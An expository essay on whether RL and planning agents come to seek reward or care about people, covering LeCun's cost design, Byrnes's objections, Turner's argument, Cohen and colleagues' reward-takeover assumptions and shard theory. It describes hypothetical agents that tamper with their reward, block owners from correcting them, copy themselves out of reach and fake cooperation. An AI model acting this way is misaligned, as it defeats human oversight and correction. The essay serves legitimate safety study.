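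### Little reinforcement learning, but an explicit objective

LeCun called one part of his 2022 paper "Reward is not enough", in answer to Silver and colleagues. A single reward number carries little information, he argues, so an agent that learns only from rewards needs an enormous number of trials. In slides for an April 2022 colloquium, he compared machine learning to a cake, with predicting one part of the data from another as the cake itself and pure reinforcement learning as the cherry. Prediction supplies millions of bits per sample, while pure reinforcement learning supplies a few bits for some samples.

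LeCun's agent uses little RL, but it is still just as much an optimizer. When it plans, it calculates the cost of predicted outcomes and chooses the actions with the lowest total, much as AIXI does. A model-free policy need not compare outcomes or represent a goal, so researchers have to work out what it is pursuing, if anything. Sutton's OaK agent would also plan, but in most RL the agent must discover an unknown reward function by acting. LeCun's agent has its intrinsic cost built in and can apply it to states it has only imagined.

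LeCun's design also has all three properties of the optimizer picture: every cost feeds into one number, the agent's ultimate goal is to minimize the intrinsic cost "over the long run", and neither learning nor anyone outside the agent may modify that cost. The last rule is meant to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, but it would also stop people from correcting a mistake in the cost. Silver and Sutton, by contrast, count on users to revise the reward.

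Two features could make the agent less unified. The learned policies choose actions without computing the cost, so in familiar situations the robot would act out of habit. The configurator also changes the weights from task to task. If it chose them to reduce the intrinsic cost over the agent's lifetime, the agent would still have one goal. But LeCun leaves open how the configurator would choose subgoals, and calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal.

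V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from videos that people made, so it is not strictly an example of learning from experience. But it uses human data differently from a language model, which acts by producing the text it predicts. In V-JEPA 2, a separate planner chooses the actions, so videos of people helping one another would improve the system's predictions without giving it a habit of helping.

### Guardrail costs and Byrnes's objections

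The agent's concern for people would therefore have to come mainly from its costs. LeCun refers to cost terms that implement "safety guardrails", and Meta AI lists the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things the intrinsic cost could measure. For example, a term could be very high whenever the robot moves a knife close to a person. Before the robot moved, the actor would reject a plan with that predicted result. Engineers could add the term directly, so the robot wouldn't have to learn from near misses, and it would apply to every task the robot planned.

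A guardrail of this kind works only if the world model predicts the dangerous state and the cost term penalizes it. Because the costs are added together, with weights controlled by the configurator, a large enough reduction in other costs could also outweigh the penalty. LeCun recognizes part of this problem, warning that complex changes to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. He prefers to make such changes in the critic.

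LeCun has presented the architecture as a path to AI that is "controllable and steerable". Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that this depends on costs that nobody knows how to write. He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity, which LeCun names as likely intrinsic costs. A robot that wants a full battery may foresee that people could decline to recharge it, which gives it a reason to secure a supply that they can't cut off. An agent may need curiosity to learn, and removing all three costs would still not be enough, because an AI that wants to design a better solar cell also has reasons to gather resources and avoid interference. LeCun has argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, but Byrnes's argument requires only a goal and some foresight, as with Omohundro's chess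 robot.

Other costs would have to make the agent care about people. LeCun mentions a low cost for perceiving joy in nearby humans but doesn't say how to compute it, so Byrnes sketches a method. Workers watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is feeling joy, praising the robot or in pain. Engineers train a network to reproduce a weighted average of the scores, then freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. A robot that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin drips might then score almost perfectly, because its delirious victims would thank it and feel no pain. Byrnes doesn't say that the robot would necessarily want to do this, but he guesses that some failure of this kind would be pretty likely.

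LeCun's actual design might do somewhat better. The intrinsic cost receives the perception module's estimate of the world, not raw video, and that estimate could include the fact that the people are captives. But if perception kept learning while the cost stayed fixed, the numbers reaching the cost could change meaning. Engineers could freeze perception too, as Assran and colleagues did with their encoder, but then it would stop learning. LeCun also suggests that an agent could infer an objective by watching expert teachers, though he places the result in the trainable critic, not in the intrinsic cost, which he wants to protect from change.

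Byrnes's other main objection concerns the critic, which has to judge plans unlike anything the agent has experienced. Suppose it judges most plans well but badly underestimates the cost of a few. An agent that considers a handful of ordinary plans will rarely run into those errors. The critic's mistakes matter more with a powerful planner, because searching an enormous range of plans for the lowest predicted cost is likely to turn up the underestimated ones. The frozen scoring network has the same weakness. Byrnes imagines an AI that edits films until some odd texture produces an absurdly high score.

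Assran and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. They limited each movement of the arm to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were too unlike the training data. This is a minor drawback for a robot moving cups across a table. A similar limit would be a much bigger one for an AI meant to invent new technology, because its value would lie in finding plans that nobody had tried.

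Replanning would correct some of these mistakes. If an action led to a higher intrinsic cost than the critic had predicted, the agent would change course and retrain the critic. Replanning doesn't help when the first mistake is irreversible. It also can't reveal a fault in the intrinsic cost, because the agent judges its results by that same cost, so in the heroin case the plan would appear to be working.

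Byrnes thinks a good intrinsic cost is possible in principle, since something in the human brain makes most people care about others. But he doesn't accept that a vision paper can leave this detail for later. He argues that if bioengineers proposed to create a new intelligent species, they should stop all other work until they knew how to make it care about people or stay under human control.

### LeCun's position in 2026

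LeCun has since left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs, which is building world models with a reported $1 billion in funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His co-founder Pascale Fung described the company's direction in a talk at a machine learning conference in July 2026, published in Chinese by 雷峰网 (Leiphone) as *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026). She wants agents in smart glasses that infer what the wearer is trying to do and offer help, and robots that break down a request such as "clean my room" into subtasks and then into motor movements. In both cases the goal comes from the user and changes with the task. This is closer to the photographs used to give V-JEPA 2 its goals than to the permanent drives in the 2022 paper.

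At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, LeCun repeated that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, and he called AI-run cyberattacks and bioterrorism unrealistic in the short term (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). He said an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge, but not within three years. He would regulate uses of AI, such as those in health and transport, under existing rules, instead of regulating the technology itself.

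Much of this reassurance depends on the limits of language models, so it doesn't apply to the systems that LeCun expects to overcome those limits. Alliancy's reporter remarked that the world models LeCun wants to build seem to be the ones to worry about.

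## Whether training on reward produces an agent that seeks reward

LeCun's agent computes a cost every time it plans, so its builders know what it is trying to minimize. In most RL, builders can't be sure what the agent is trying to do, because the reward function runs during training and the finished agent may never use it. Whether the agent comes to pursue reward depends largely on whether the reward is used only to update the agent or also to choose its next action.

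### The policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods are a common form of model-free RL. The policy is a network with adjustable settings θ (theta), and π_θ(a|s) is the probability it gives to action a in situation s. The designers want to raise the average total reward J(θ). This is a sum over every possible episode τ (tau) of the episode's probability times its total reward:

J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ)

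The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. Changing θ alters the probabilities of episodes but not their rewards. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)

An episode's probability is a product of the policy's choices and the world's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the world's responses drop out because θ doesn't affect them. The algorithm can then estimate the gradient by running some episodes, and after each one it makes the change

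θ ← θ + α R(τ) Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

The ∇log π term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The reward and the step size α set how far to move.

Suppose the heating agent has a single setting, which gives it a 50% chance of turning the boiler on. With α at 0.1, turning it on and earning 3 points raises that chance to about 54%, earning 6 points raises it to 57%, and earning nothing leaves it at 50%. The policy still takes in the time and temperature and outputs a probability. It doesn't store the reward as an aim, and a programmer could delete the reward function after training without changing how the agent heats the house.

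The derivation shows that training climbs towards higher reward. It leaves open what the trained network represents or pursues.

### Turner's argument and the replies

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. He suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" makes people think of pleasure. He doubts that RL will usually produce a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward.

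In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about trash, cans and arm movements, so the presses strengthen rules such as "if there is trash ahead, grab it". Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but it hasn't been trained to act for the sake of button presses. A robot that wants trash put away also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead. The researcher Quintin Pope added that the robot would probably still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values, which would mean seeking power but not reward.

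One objection is that training selects agents for high reward and so must produce reward seekers. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness and didn't produce animals that aim at fitness. Selection for reward also favours pursuing anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Later experiments with the video game CoinRun exploit this ambiguity. Selection therefore need not produce reward seekers, but this argument doesn't show which of the equally successful tendencies a network will learn.

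Another objection comes from theorems guaranteeing that certain RL algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for instance, passes the value of a very rewarding state back to every state from which the agent could reach it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the agent would set off to find it. Turner replies that the guarantees don't apply to real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

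In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods. He had already accepted that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doubted that real training leads towards AIXI. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a response from May 2023, keeps only a narrower claim that is hard to dispute, namely that a policy trained with current methods "does not necessarily" act to maximize the reward function.

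Turner's stronger prediction, that reward won't be the agent's main goal, depends on the agent learning to care about other things before it can think about reward, as the robot does with trash. But a language model has read about reward before its RL begins, so RL can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has since accepted this point, though he still doubts that ordinary RL alone would turn a model into a reward optimizer.

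The argument is also weaker for a policy with memory. If training keeps putting an agent in unfamiliar video games and lets it play each one 50 times, the agent has to use its early scores to work out what earns points in that game, then do more of it. A policy-gradient algorithm would strengthen this habit, which looks a lot like deliberate pursuit of reward. Silver and Sutton want agents that adapt to new users and surroundings over months, and training for this would encourage the same habit.

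### MuZero's decision rule

A planner can use reward at the moment of choice. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, learned board games and Atari video games with a model of its own making. Given a state and an action, the model predicts the next state and the reward for that step. A value function estimates the reward still to come after the last predicted state. MuZero scores a sequence of k actions as

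G = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r̂_k + γ^k v̂_k

where the r̂'s are predicted rewards, v̂ is the estimated value at the end, and γ is the discount. It examines many sequences and averages the scores of those that begin with the same action. A policy network suggests which actions deserve attention first, and the search returns most often to promising actions with high averages. MuZero then usually plays the action it has examined most.

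Without its predictions of reward and value, MuZero would have only its policy network to choose actions. So an estimate of reward, which can be wrong, guides its choices. Turner says a model-free policy need not be guided by such an estimate.

### A switch that pays more than the task

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 point a step for stacking boxes, in ten-step episodes. Two steps away is a switch that makes the reward counter add 5 points a step whatever the robot does. Stacking boxes for the whole episode earns 10 points. Walking to the switch earns nothing for two steps and then 5 points for each of the remaining eight, or 40 in total.

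The first case is a model-free policy that decides at the start of each episode whether to head for the switch, with a 1% chance of doing so. It has a 61% chance of never heading for the switch in 50 episodes. Most policy-gradient systems subtract the average reward from the actual reward before each update, so an average reward leaves the policy unchanged. After 50 episodes worth 10 points each, the chance of heading for the switch is still 1%, because the 40 points can't affect a policy that has never received them.

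Then the policy heads for the switch once by chance and earns a reward 30 points above average. With α at 0.1, this raises its chance of heading there again from 1% to about 16%. A second success, measured against the same average, raises it to about 71%. Turner discusses a similar case and recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee the effects of pressing it.

A planner with an accurate reward model predicts 10 points for the boxes and 40 for the switch, so it goes to the switch the first time, without having to discover the reward by chance. It would prefer the boxes only if it discounted future reward heavily, with γ below about 0.45. The model must already be accurate about a switch that the robot has never used, perhaps because the robot understands how the counter works.

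The last robot plans only two steps ahead and estimates the reward after that with a value function it learned while stacking boxes. That function assigns 1 point to each remaining step. At the switch, with eight steps left, its estimate is 8 points, but the true figure is 40. The robot compares 0 + 0 + 8 for going to the switch with 1 + 1 + 8 for stacking boxes, so it keeps stacking.

| Robot | Its score for boxes | Its score for the switch | Behaviour |
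|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that never tried the switch | none | none | Almost always stacks boxes |
| Same policy after one lucky try | none | none | Goes to the switch in about 16% of episodes |
| Planner with an accurate reward model | 10 | 40 | Goes to the switch |
| Planner with a value function from box stacking | 10 | 8 | Stacks boxes |

The two robots that go to the switch would behave differently if engineers disconnected it from the counter. The lucky policy has learned to go to the switch, so it would keep going there until further training removed the habit. The planner would stop as soon as its model predicted that the switch no longer produced reward. Only the planner is clearly pursuing reward, but an observer could easily confuse the two robots while the switch still worked.

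The robot with the faulty value function is safer here only by accident. If it had overestimated the value of the switch, or of something harmful, it would have pursued that instead. Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton compares this to the many people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would trigger the brain's reward, but their learned value function rates it as bad. Byrnes adds that if an agent plans to edit its reward function or copy itself somewhere its owners can't reach, retraining its value function afterwards is too late.

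### Which reward the planner predicts

The planner with the accurate model went to the switch because it predicted the reward the counter would record. It could instead predict how many boxes it would stack and apply the original rule of 1 point per box-stacking step. Going to the switch would score 0, so the robot would stack boxes even though its model of the switch was accurate.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this principle current-RF optimization in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, where RF stands for reward function. The agent judges every predicted future by the reward function it has now, so rewriting the function gains it nothing. But the robot may still have a reason to feed the function false inputs, for example by putting a photograph of stacked boxes in front of the camera. It may also have a reason to stop its owners from improving the function, like a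 fitness agent that wants to keep its present score.

An agent could also treat each reward as evidence about a hidden quantity that determines what is valuable, as De Font Reaulx describes in slides from 2026. Other information can then change what the agent wants. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without having eaten any donuts in the meantime. A robot of this kind would have less reason to use the switch, since a counter that gives reward regardless of the boxes is no longer evidence about them. Standard RL is the special case in which the agent both learns from reward and pursues it.

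### When an agent would intervene in its own reward

The agent has to infer its goal from the rewards it gets, and Cohen and colleagues think it may conclude that the goal is to be sent reward. In the heating example, reward could follow the warmth of the room or the thermometer's reading, and both hypotheses fit the training data perfectly. The agent can test them by holding a hot-water bottle to the thermometer. If its reward goes up, it has a reason to control the thermometer and to stop anyone from interfering.

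They need six assumptions to get from there to an agent that takes over its reward, and these are not equally secure:

1. **The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.** A planner that copes with unfamiliar situations probably has to. A policy that has learned to stack boxes need not have any hypothesis about reward. An agent that works out how to score in a new game has hypotheses about the game, but perhaps none about the computer that records the score.
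2. **It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and knows when finding something out is worth the cost.** Suppose the warehouse planner gives the switch a 10% chance of working. Trying it costs 6 points on average in that episode (10 minus 10% of 40). If it works, the robot gains 30 points in every later episode, or 3 on average, so the experiment pays off when more than two episodes remain. AIXI makes such calculations in full. MuZero explores mostly through random noise and a preference for less-examined moves, so it only roughly fits the assumption.
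3. **It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.** This looks false for a program that has only ever seen chess positions. "Winning brings reward" is a far simpler theory than one about a computer that simulates a chessboard and stores the result in memory. An agent that already understands sensors, computers and people would find the two theories much closer in complexity. Nobody has measured such biases in a capable agent, and much of the argument depends on them.
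4. **Testing the hypotheses is cheap.** It is cheap for an agent with a long future. It would be expensive if owners could reliably detect tampering and shut the agent down, or if the agent cared only about the current episode.
5. **If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.** This is doubtful for an agent that can only exchange text with one person in a sealed room. It is more plausible for an agent that can run code, use the internet and operate machines, as Silver and Sutton's would.
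6. **A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent, if winning is possible.** The assumption concerns capability, and it becomes plausible only when the agent is far ahead of the people and security systems guarding its reward. An agent with roughly human abilities could fail even if it wanted to succeed.

The argument therefore applies much better to a long-term planner in the open world than to a chess program or a policy trained on one task. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to break the chain and have concerns about all of them. A myopic agent, which cares only about the near future, has less reason to experiment. With quantilization, the agent chooses at random among the better actions in a safe range, such as those a person might take, instead of searching for the single best plan. This gives up some unfamiliar strategies, much as myopia gives up long-term planning.

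If the reward depends on the room's actual warmth instead of a reading, the agent might have to pursue a reward it can't observe. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that such problems are in general unlearnable, even with assumptions that rule out irreversible mistakes. Two situations could look identical to the agent but differ in reward, and it could never learn from experience which one it was in. The designers would have to add an assumption about how the warmth relates to what the agent can see.

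### Which goals a reward can express

The reward hypothesis, that a reward can represent any goal, could be true even if no trained agent ever pursued its reward. But it fails in some simple cases, at least if the reward depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and can turn left or right in each. Its owner wants it to turn the same way both times, and doesn't mind which. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ those in the second. Two lefts and two rights must both beat a mixture, so

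(L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂) > (L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂)

But both sides contain the same four numbers, so they are equal, and no choice of rewards works. The owner can fix this by letting the robot remember its first turn and making the second reward depend on that turn. Many goals that seem impossible to express with rewards can be expressed once the description of the situation includes enough history.

Even when a reward function can express a goal, designers may specify it incorrectly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will help them get it. An owner might give a cleaning robot 1 point a day for a clean kitchen and 0.1 for each bottle of detergent it buys, because cleaning requires detergent. A robot that can order 50 bottles a day then earns 5 points from shopping,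 five times what it earns for a clean kitchen.

### General agents and world models

Turner restricted his claim to model-free training. That limit is less reassuring because Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, capable agents must contain world models. Their agent receives a goal as an input, such as "reach the engineer" or a series of subgoals in a set order. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. The agent's failure rate δ (delta) measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ at 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as that agent. If the agent meets this standard for goals up to depth n, anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves.

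A robot pushing a door that opens 70% of the time illustrates the method. A researcher lets the robot choose between two goals: having the door open more than 60 times in 100 pushes, or at most 60 times. A competent robot chooses "more than 60" because it is more likely to succeed. If the threshold is 80, it chooses "at most 80". By moving the threshold until the choice changes, the researcher can learn that the door opens about 70% of the time without the robot reporting anything.

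The theorem bounds the error in each recovered probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P at 0.9, n at 101 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045. It shrinks as the agent succeeds more often or handles deeper goals. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees all of it and can get from any state to any other. The result doesn't extend to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal for every immediate goal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

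They also tested a version of the method on agents trained from random experience in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The recovered world model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. It also shows that less general agents already contain enough information to recover a world model, because goals that combine two alternatives are sufficient.

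"Model-free" therefore describes how an agent learned, not what it knows. An agent trained by policy gradients to handle long and varied tasks will contain a model of its actions' consequences. If the reward machinery is part of its environment, that model may include what happens when somebody presses the button. This weakens Turner's restriction as a safeguard for general agents.

The theorem doesn't show that such an agent plans with its model, as MuZero does. Richens and colleagues state that it proves only that the policy encodes the model. Their environment has no reward function, and the model they recover describes how states follow one another, so it contains nothing about what the agent values. The agents in the theorem pursue whatever goal they are given, so they can be skilled at many goals without being committed to any of them. General competence of this kind requires knowledge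 of the world, but not the optimizer picture's single persistent goal.

### When reward seeking might emerge

Turner himself suggested that training on many different tasks could favour reward seeking, because it may reinforce thoughts about reward on every task but reinforce a specialized skill only on the task it suits. He thought other motives could benefit in the same way. *Physics of RL*, a March 2026 essay, turns this suggestion into a mathematical model.

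The model divides an agent's attempts at a task into two kinds. In some attempts the agent reasons about how to get reward, for example by asking what the grader is looking for, and then acts on the answer. In the others it just does the task. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, A their average reward and B the average reward of the others, then the agent's expected reward is pA + (1 − p)B. Policy-gradient training pushes p upwards with a force proportional to

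p(1 − p)(A − B)

Training makes reward seeking more common only if it earns more reward than ordinary behaviour, and the increase starts slowly if reward seeking is rare. Suppose an agent seeks reward in 0.1% of attempts (p), and its average reward is 0.6 in those attempts (A) and 0.4 in the rest (B). The training pressure toward reward seeking, p(1 − p)(A − B), is then about 0.0002. Meanwhile, the other 99.9% of attempts improve the ordinary skill, so B can catch up with A before p has grown much, in which case reward seeking never takes hold.

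Suppose instead that the agent trains on 1,000 tasks at once, and that learning to think about reward on one task carries over fully to the others, while ordinary skills don't carry over at all. The force on p is then about 0.2, because the contributions from all the tasks add up. Each ordinary skill still improves at its old speed, so reward seeking can outcompete them. In simulations, the number of tasks needed for this rises as the initial share of reward seeking falls, roughly in a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. More realistic versions, in which tasks differ and some are more alike than others, gave the same pattern as long as reward seeking earned more reward on average than ordinary skills and transferred at least as well.

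The result depends mostly on those two conditions, which nobody has yet measured in a large training run. The essay calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, including that attempts divide into two kinds and that ordinary skill doesn't help a reward-seeking agent. It proposes testing its model on small language models in which researchers can set or measure the quantities. Commenters raised two further doubts. Broad training could favour harmless general skills such as arithmetic, which also helps with many tasks but isn't reward seeking. Drives tied to a particular context might also be easier to learn, because they make the best strategy for that context more obvious.

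The model's definition of reward seeking is also broader than Turner's. An agent that works out what the grader wants and does it counts as a reward seeker, even if it would never tamper with the grading system. The essay accepts that such an agent might behave well in new situations if it keeps asking what a good grader would reward.

If the model is roughly right, the kind of agent Silver and Sutton describe would be more likely to seek reward than a game-playing program, because it would learn many tasks in one lifetime. How much more likely depends on the initial value of p. A language model has already learned about reward from its training text, which may raise p at the start. Silver's superlearner would have no such text, so it might begin with p close to zero. But in Sutton's design the agent senses its reward directly and predicts it when planning, so it would represent reward from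 the start, and the policy-gradient argument against reward seeking would not apply to it.

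## Imitation and reward as sources of motives, with humans as the test case

An agent that doesn't seek reward may still want other things, and whether people are safe around it depends partly on whether it cares about their welfare. Steven Byrnes thinks agents built on RL and planning usually won't, based on his analysis of where a system's motives come from. Humans are an obvious difficulty for this view, because on his account they learn from reward, and most of them care about somebody.

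### From watching people to indifference

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argues that an AI that builds up a company or invents a new branch of science must have some process for finding the right actions, since choosing at random would essentially never work. He thinks only imitation and what he calls consequentialism work well enough. A consequentialist system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, as reinforcement learning (RL) and planning algorithms do.

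A model that learns to imitate people also picks up human motives. If it learns to predict how a decent person answers a letter, it can also answer letters decently. In human writing, people who act kindly usually go on doing so when circumstances change, so a model that copies them mostly copies kindness that lasts. Later training on ratings favours kind answers, but raters can't tell lasting kindness from kindness that would end at the first good opportunity. *Foom & Doom 2* therefore attributes the prevalence of lasting kindness to the human text, not the ratings.

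Unlike an imitation learner, an RL agent gets information about how the world works from watching people. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people who queue get it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. This gives the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already likes ice cream. Learning what other people feel doesn't change this, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking.

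Byrnes thinks people copy one another because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does.

So an RL agent's desires have to come from its reward function, and Byrnes's objection to Silver and Sutton's rewards and LeCun's costs applies again. He adds that capable agents turn mild objectives into harsh ones. For instance, a penalty for lying applies only to lies that somebody detects, so the agent learns to avoid getting caught. He thinks an agent would be indifferent to people unless something in its design made them matter, just as he doesn't care whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves.

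An agent indifferent to others could still behave well for a long time. If cooperation served its interests in 95% of situations, it would cooperate only in those. Byrnes compares this to psychologists' attempts to teach psychopaths to care about others, which instead made them better at faking empathy.

He says most of this does not apply to today's language models because they get their abilities mainly from imitation, as he argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. The argument applies more directly to a planner like LeCun's.

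### Mixed and inconsistent goals

Turner's work suggests that RL needn't produce an agent that maximizes reward. Byrnes accepts that it won't produce a perfect maximizer, but he doesn't think this makes the agent any safer. An agent can make mistakes, hold contradictory preferences or want something other than its reward, and still not care whether people live or die. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

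This reply keeps the claim about indifference but drops the assumption that one goal lies behind everything the agent does. The agent still needs some long-term goals, and Byrnes expects it to have them largely because developers want AIs that can carry out long projects. That is why they are working on RL and planning, so if a method produced agents without long-term goals, he expects them to keep working until they had fixed that "problem". This is a reasonable forecast about developers, but it doesn't follow from how RL works.

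A mixture of goals could also include some concern for people. For example, an agent might happen to behave kindly early in training, earn reward for it and become kinder. Byrnes argues against this using the example of an agent that earns reward whenever its supervisor smiles. It could learn to want to be kind or to want smiles, and he expects it to want smiles. A smile is an easier concept to learn than kindness, and smiles come closer in time to the reward and accompany it more reliably. These reasons are plausible, but he hasn't measured how strong they are. At least the first wouldn't apply to an agent that already had a clear concept of kindness.

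Byrnes also believes that a superintelligence could keep preferences about how it acts, alongside its preferences about results. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend can put all their intelligence into it without looking for loopholes. *Foom & Doom 2* considers three reasons why such preferences might disappear:

- **Competition between AIs.** AIs that cared only about results might defeat the others. Byrnes expects one AI to gain control and prevent rivals from appearing, and it could do that without caring only about results.
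- **Reflection.** An AI that thought over its own preferences might discard those that weren't about results. He hasn't seen a compelling version of this argument.
- **Training.** Training favours whatever earns the most reward, and in the limit that may be an agent that thinks of nothing else. Byrnes takes this one seriously, because the usual reward functions score only outward behaviour and its results.

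He is therefore pessimistic mainly because of the kind of reward function developers use, and he thinks a different kind could work because he believes people already have one.

### The innate reward function

Byrnes holds that the human brain chooses voluntary actions by RL and planning, without anything like the imitation in pretraining. He also thinks people really care about one another. When a commenter attributed most human kindness to incentives, Byrnes described an elderly woman alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard, where nobody would ever know what she did. She could torture her daughter out of curiosity, wash the dishes, or try to comfort her. He predicted that more than 90% of people in her place would comfort her. The commenter agreed that such feelings exist, particularly between parents and children, but thought they were weak compared with other incentives.

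Byrnes attributes the caring to innate drives. The hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain, produce something like a reward when a hungry person eats and a penalty when someone is hurt. He thinks they also supply rewards that lead to compassion, pride and the wish to fit in. If someone says they value freedom because it leads to some other good, we can ask why they care about that good. Byrnes argues that these questions must end at something that simply feels good or bad, and that an innate drive must cause that feeling.

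The human reward function would have to be unusual to do this. Byrnes calls it "non-behaviorist", meaning that the reward depends partly on what the person is thinking, not only on what they do or what happens. Someone who thinks about a friend's pain can feel bad at once, even if nobody else could know about the thought, so this kind of penalty doesn't merely teach people to avoid detection.

He guesses that compassion and norm-following take the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. He doesn't know what that code would be, and finding out is a large part of his research. That is also why he called for a field of reward function design in December 2025. He estimates that roughly a thousand times more money and effort goes into making RL agents powerful than into making them safe.

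Programmers would have one advantage over evolution, because they can write an AI's drives themselves. Evolution could shape people's desires only by selecting genes that built drives, which then shaped desires over a lifetime. Byrnes is therefore somewhat more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI.

### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope have a different explanation, which they call shard theory. It extends Turner's idea that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. In this theory, a person's values are a collection of shards, which are learned influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts.

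Suppose a toddler hands a toy to his baby sister, she laughs, and his brain produces a reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts active at that moment, which are about his sister, the toy and her laughter. After many such moments he has a shard that favours making her laugh whenever she is around. Other shards form around food, praise and his own safety. Once he is old enough to plan, the sister shard influences his plans, and he plans for her happiness rather than for the reward that her laughter once produced.

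Both accounts include innate rewards and learning, but they lead to different advice for AI developers. If Byrnes is right, an agent with an ordinary reward function will not come to care about people, no matter how well its trainers treat it. If shard theory is right, fairly simple rewards might be enough to make it care, provided they arrive while the agent is thinking about people in the right way. Timing and context would then matter as much as the reward function.

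Byrnes says that most discussion of shard theory concerns model-free policy-gradient training, whereas he expects powerful agents to plan. He sees this as one reason the two sides misunderstand each other. A planner with a learned value function might still have something like shards, because the value function could attach value to the sister herself. One commenter made a similar point, telling Byrnes that a planner maximizes its own internal estimate of value, which could in principle depend on learned concepts such as loyalty or keeping promises. The commenter added that a long search may find plans that score highly for loyalty without being loyal.

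The toddler's story also doesn't explain why his sister's laughter is rewarding. It has to be rewarding before the shard can form, and that looks like a social drive. Byrnes points out that plenty of sociopaths grow up in loving families, and that people who raise undomesticated animals as pets often get mauled. So a good upbringing is not enough by itself, but the missing ingredient need not be a reward that depends on thoughts. Another commenter suggested that people might start with something simpler, such as an innate liking for smiles, and learn real cooperation by living among others about as capable as themselves.

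### Declining a drug

In Byrnes's example of people who avoid an addictive drug, the disagreement between value function and reward can last a lifetime. In a simple learning rule, the value V of an action changes after each reward r by

V ← V + α(r − V)

where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose a woman has learned from warnings, and from what happened to a neighbour, to rate taking heroin at −5. Suppose also that her brain would give the first dose a reward of 20, and that α is 0.3. One dose would raise her rating to −5 + 0.3 × 25 = 2.5, and she would then be inclined to take another. If she never takes the first dose, the rating stays at −5.

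This follows naturally from shard theory, because her concern for her health and family keeps her away from an experience that would strengthen a rival desire. *Foom & Doom 2* calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and treats it as one of only two situations, along with irreversible actions, in which a disagreement between the value function and the reward matters for an agent that keeps learning. In all other cases, Byrnes argues, the agent acts, receives the reward and corrects its value function.

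So an agent that learned to value people could protect that value from later rewards, if it understood that certain experiences would change what it values. But an agent with bad values could protect them in the same way, making it harder for its developers to correct. The example also doesn't explain where the woman's concern for her family came from, which is what Byrnes and the shard theorists disagree about.

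### Values from culture

If people absorb many of their values from culture, an agent that learned among people might do the same. One reader made this argument to Byrnes, citing the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues that people inherit many of their mental tools through culture. The reader suggested that infants learn that hidden objects still exist by growing up among adults who take it for granted, not because anyone rewards them. Kindness might spread the same way, in which case it would depend less on reward than Byrnes supposes.

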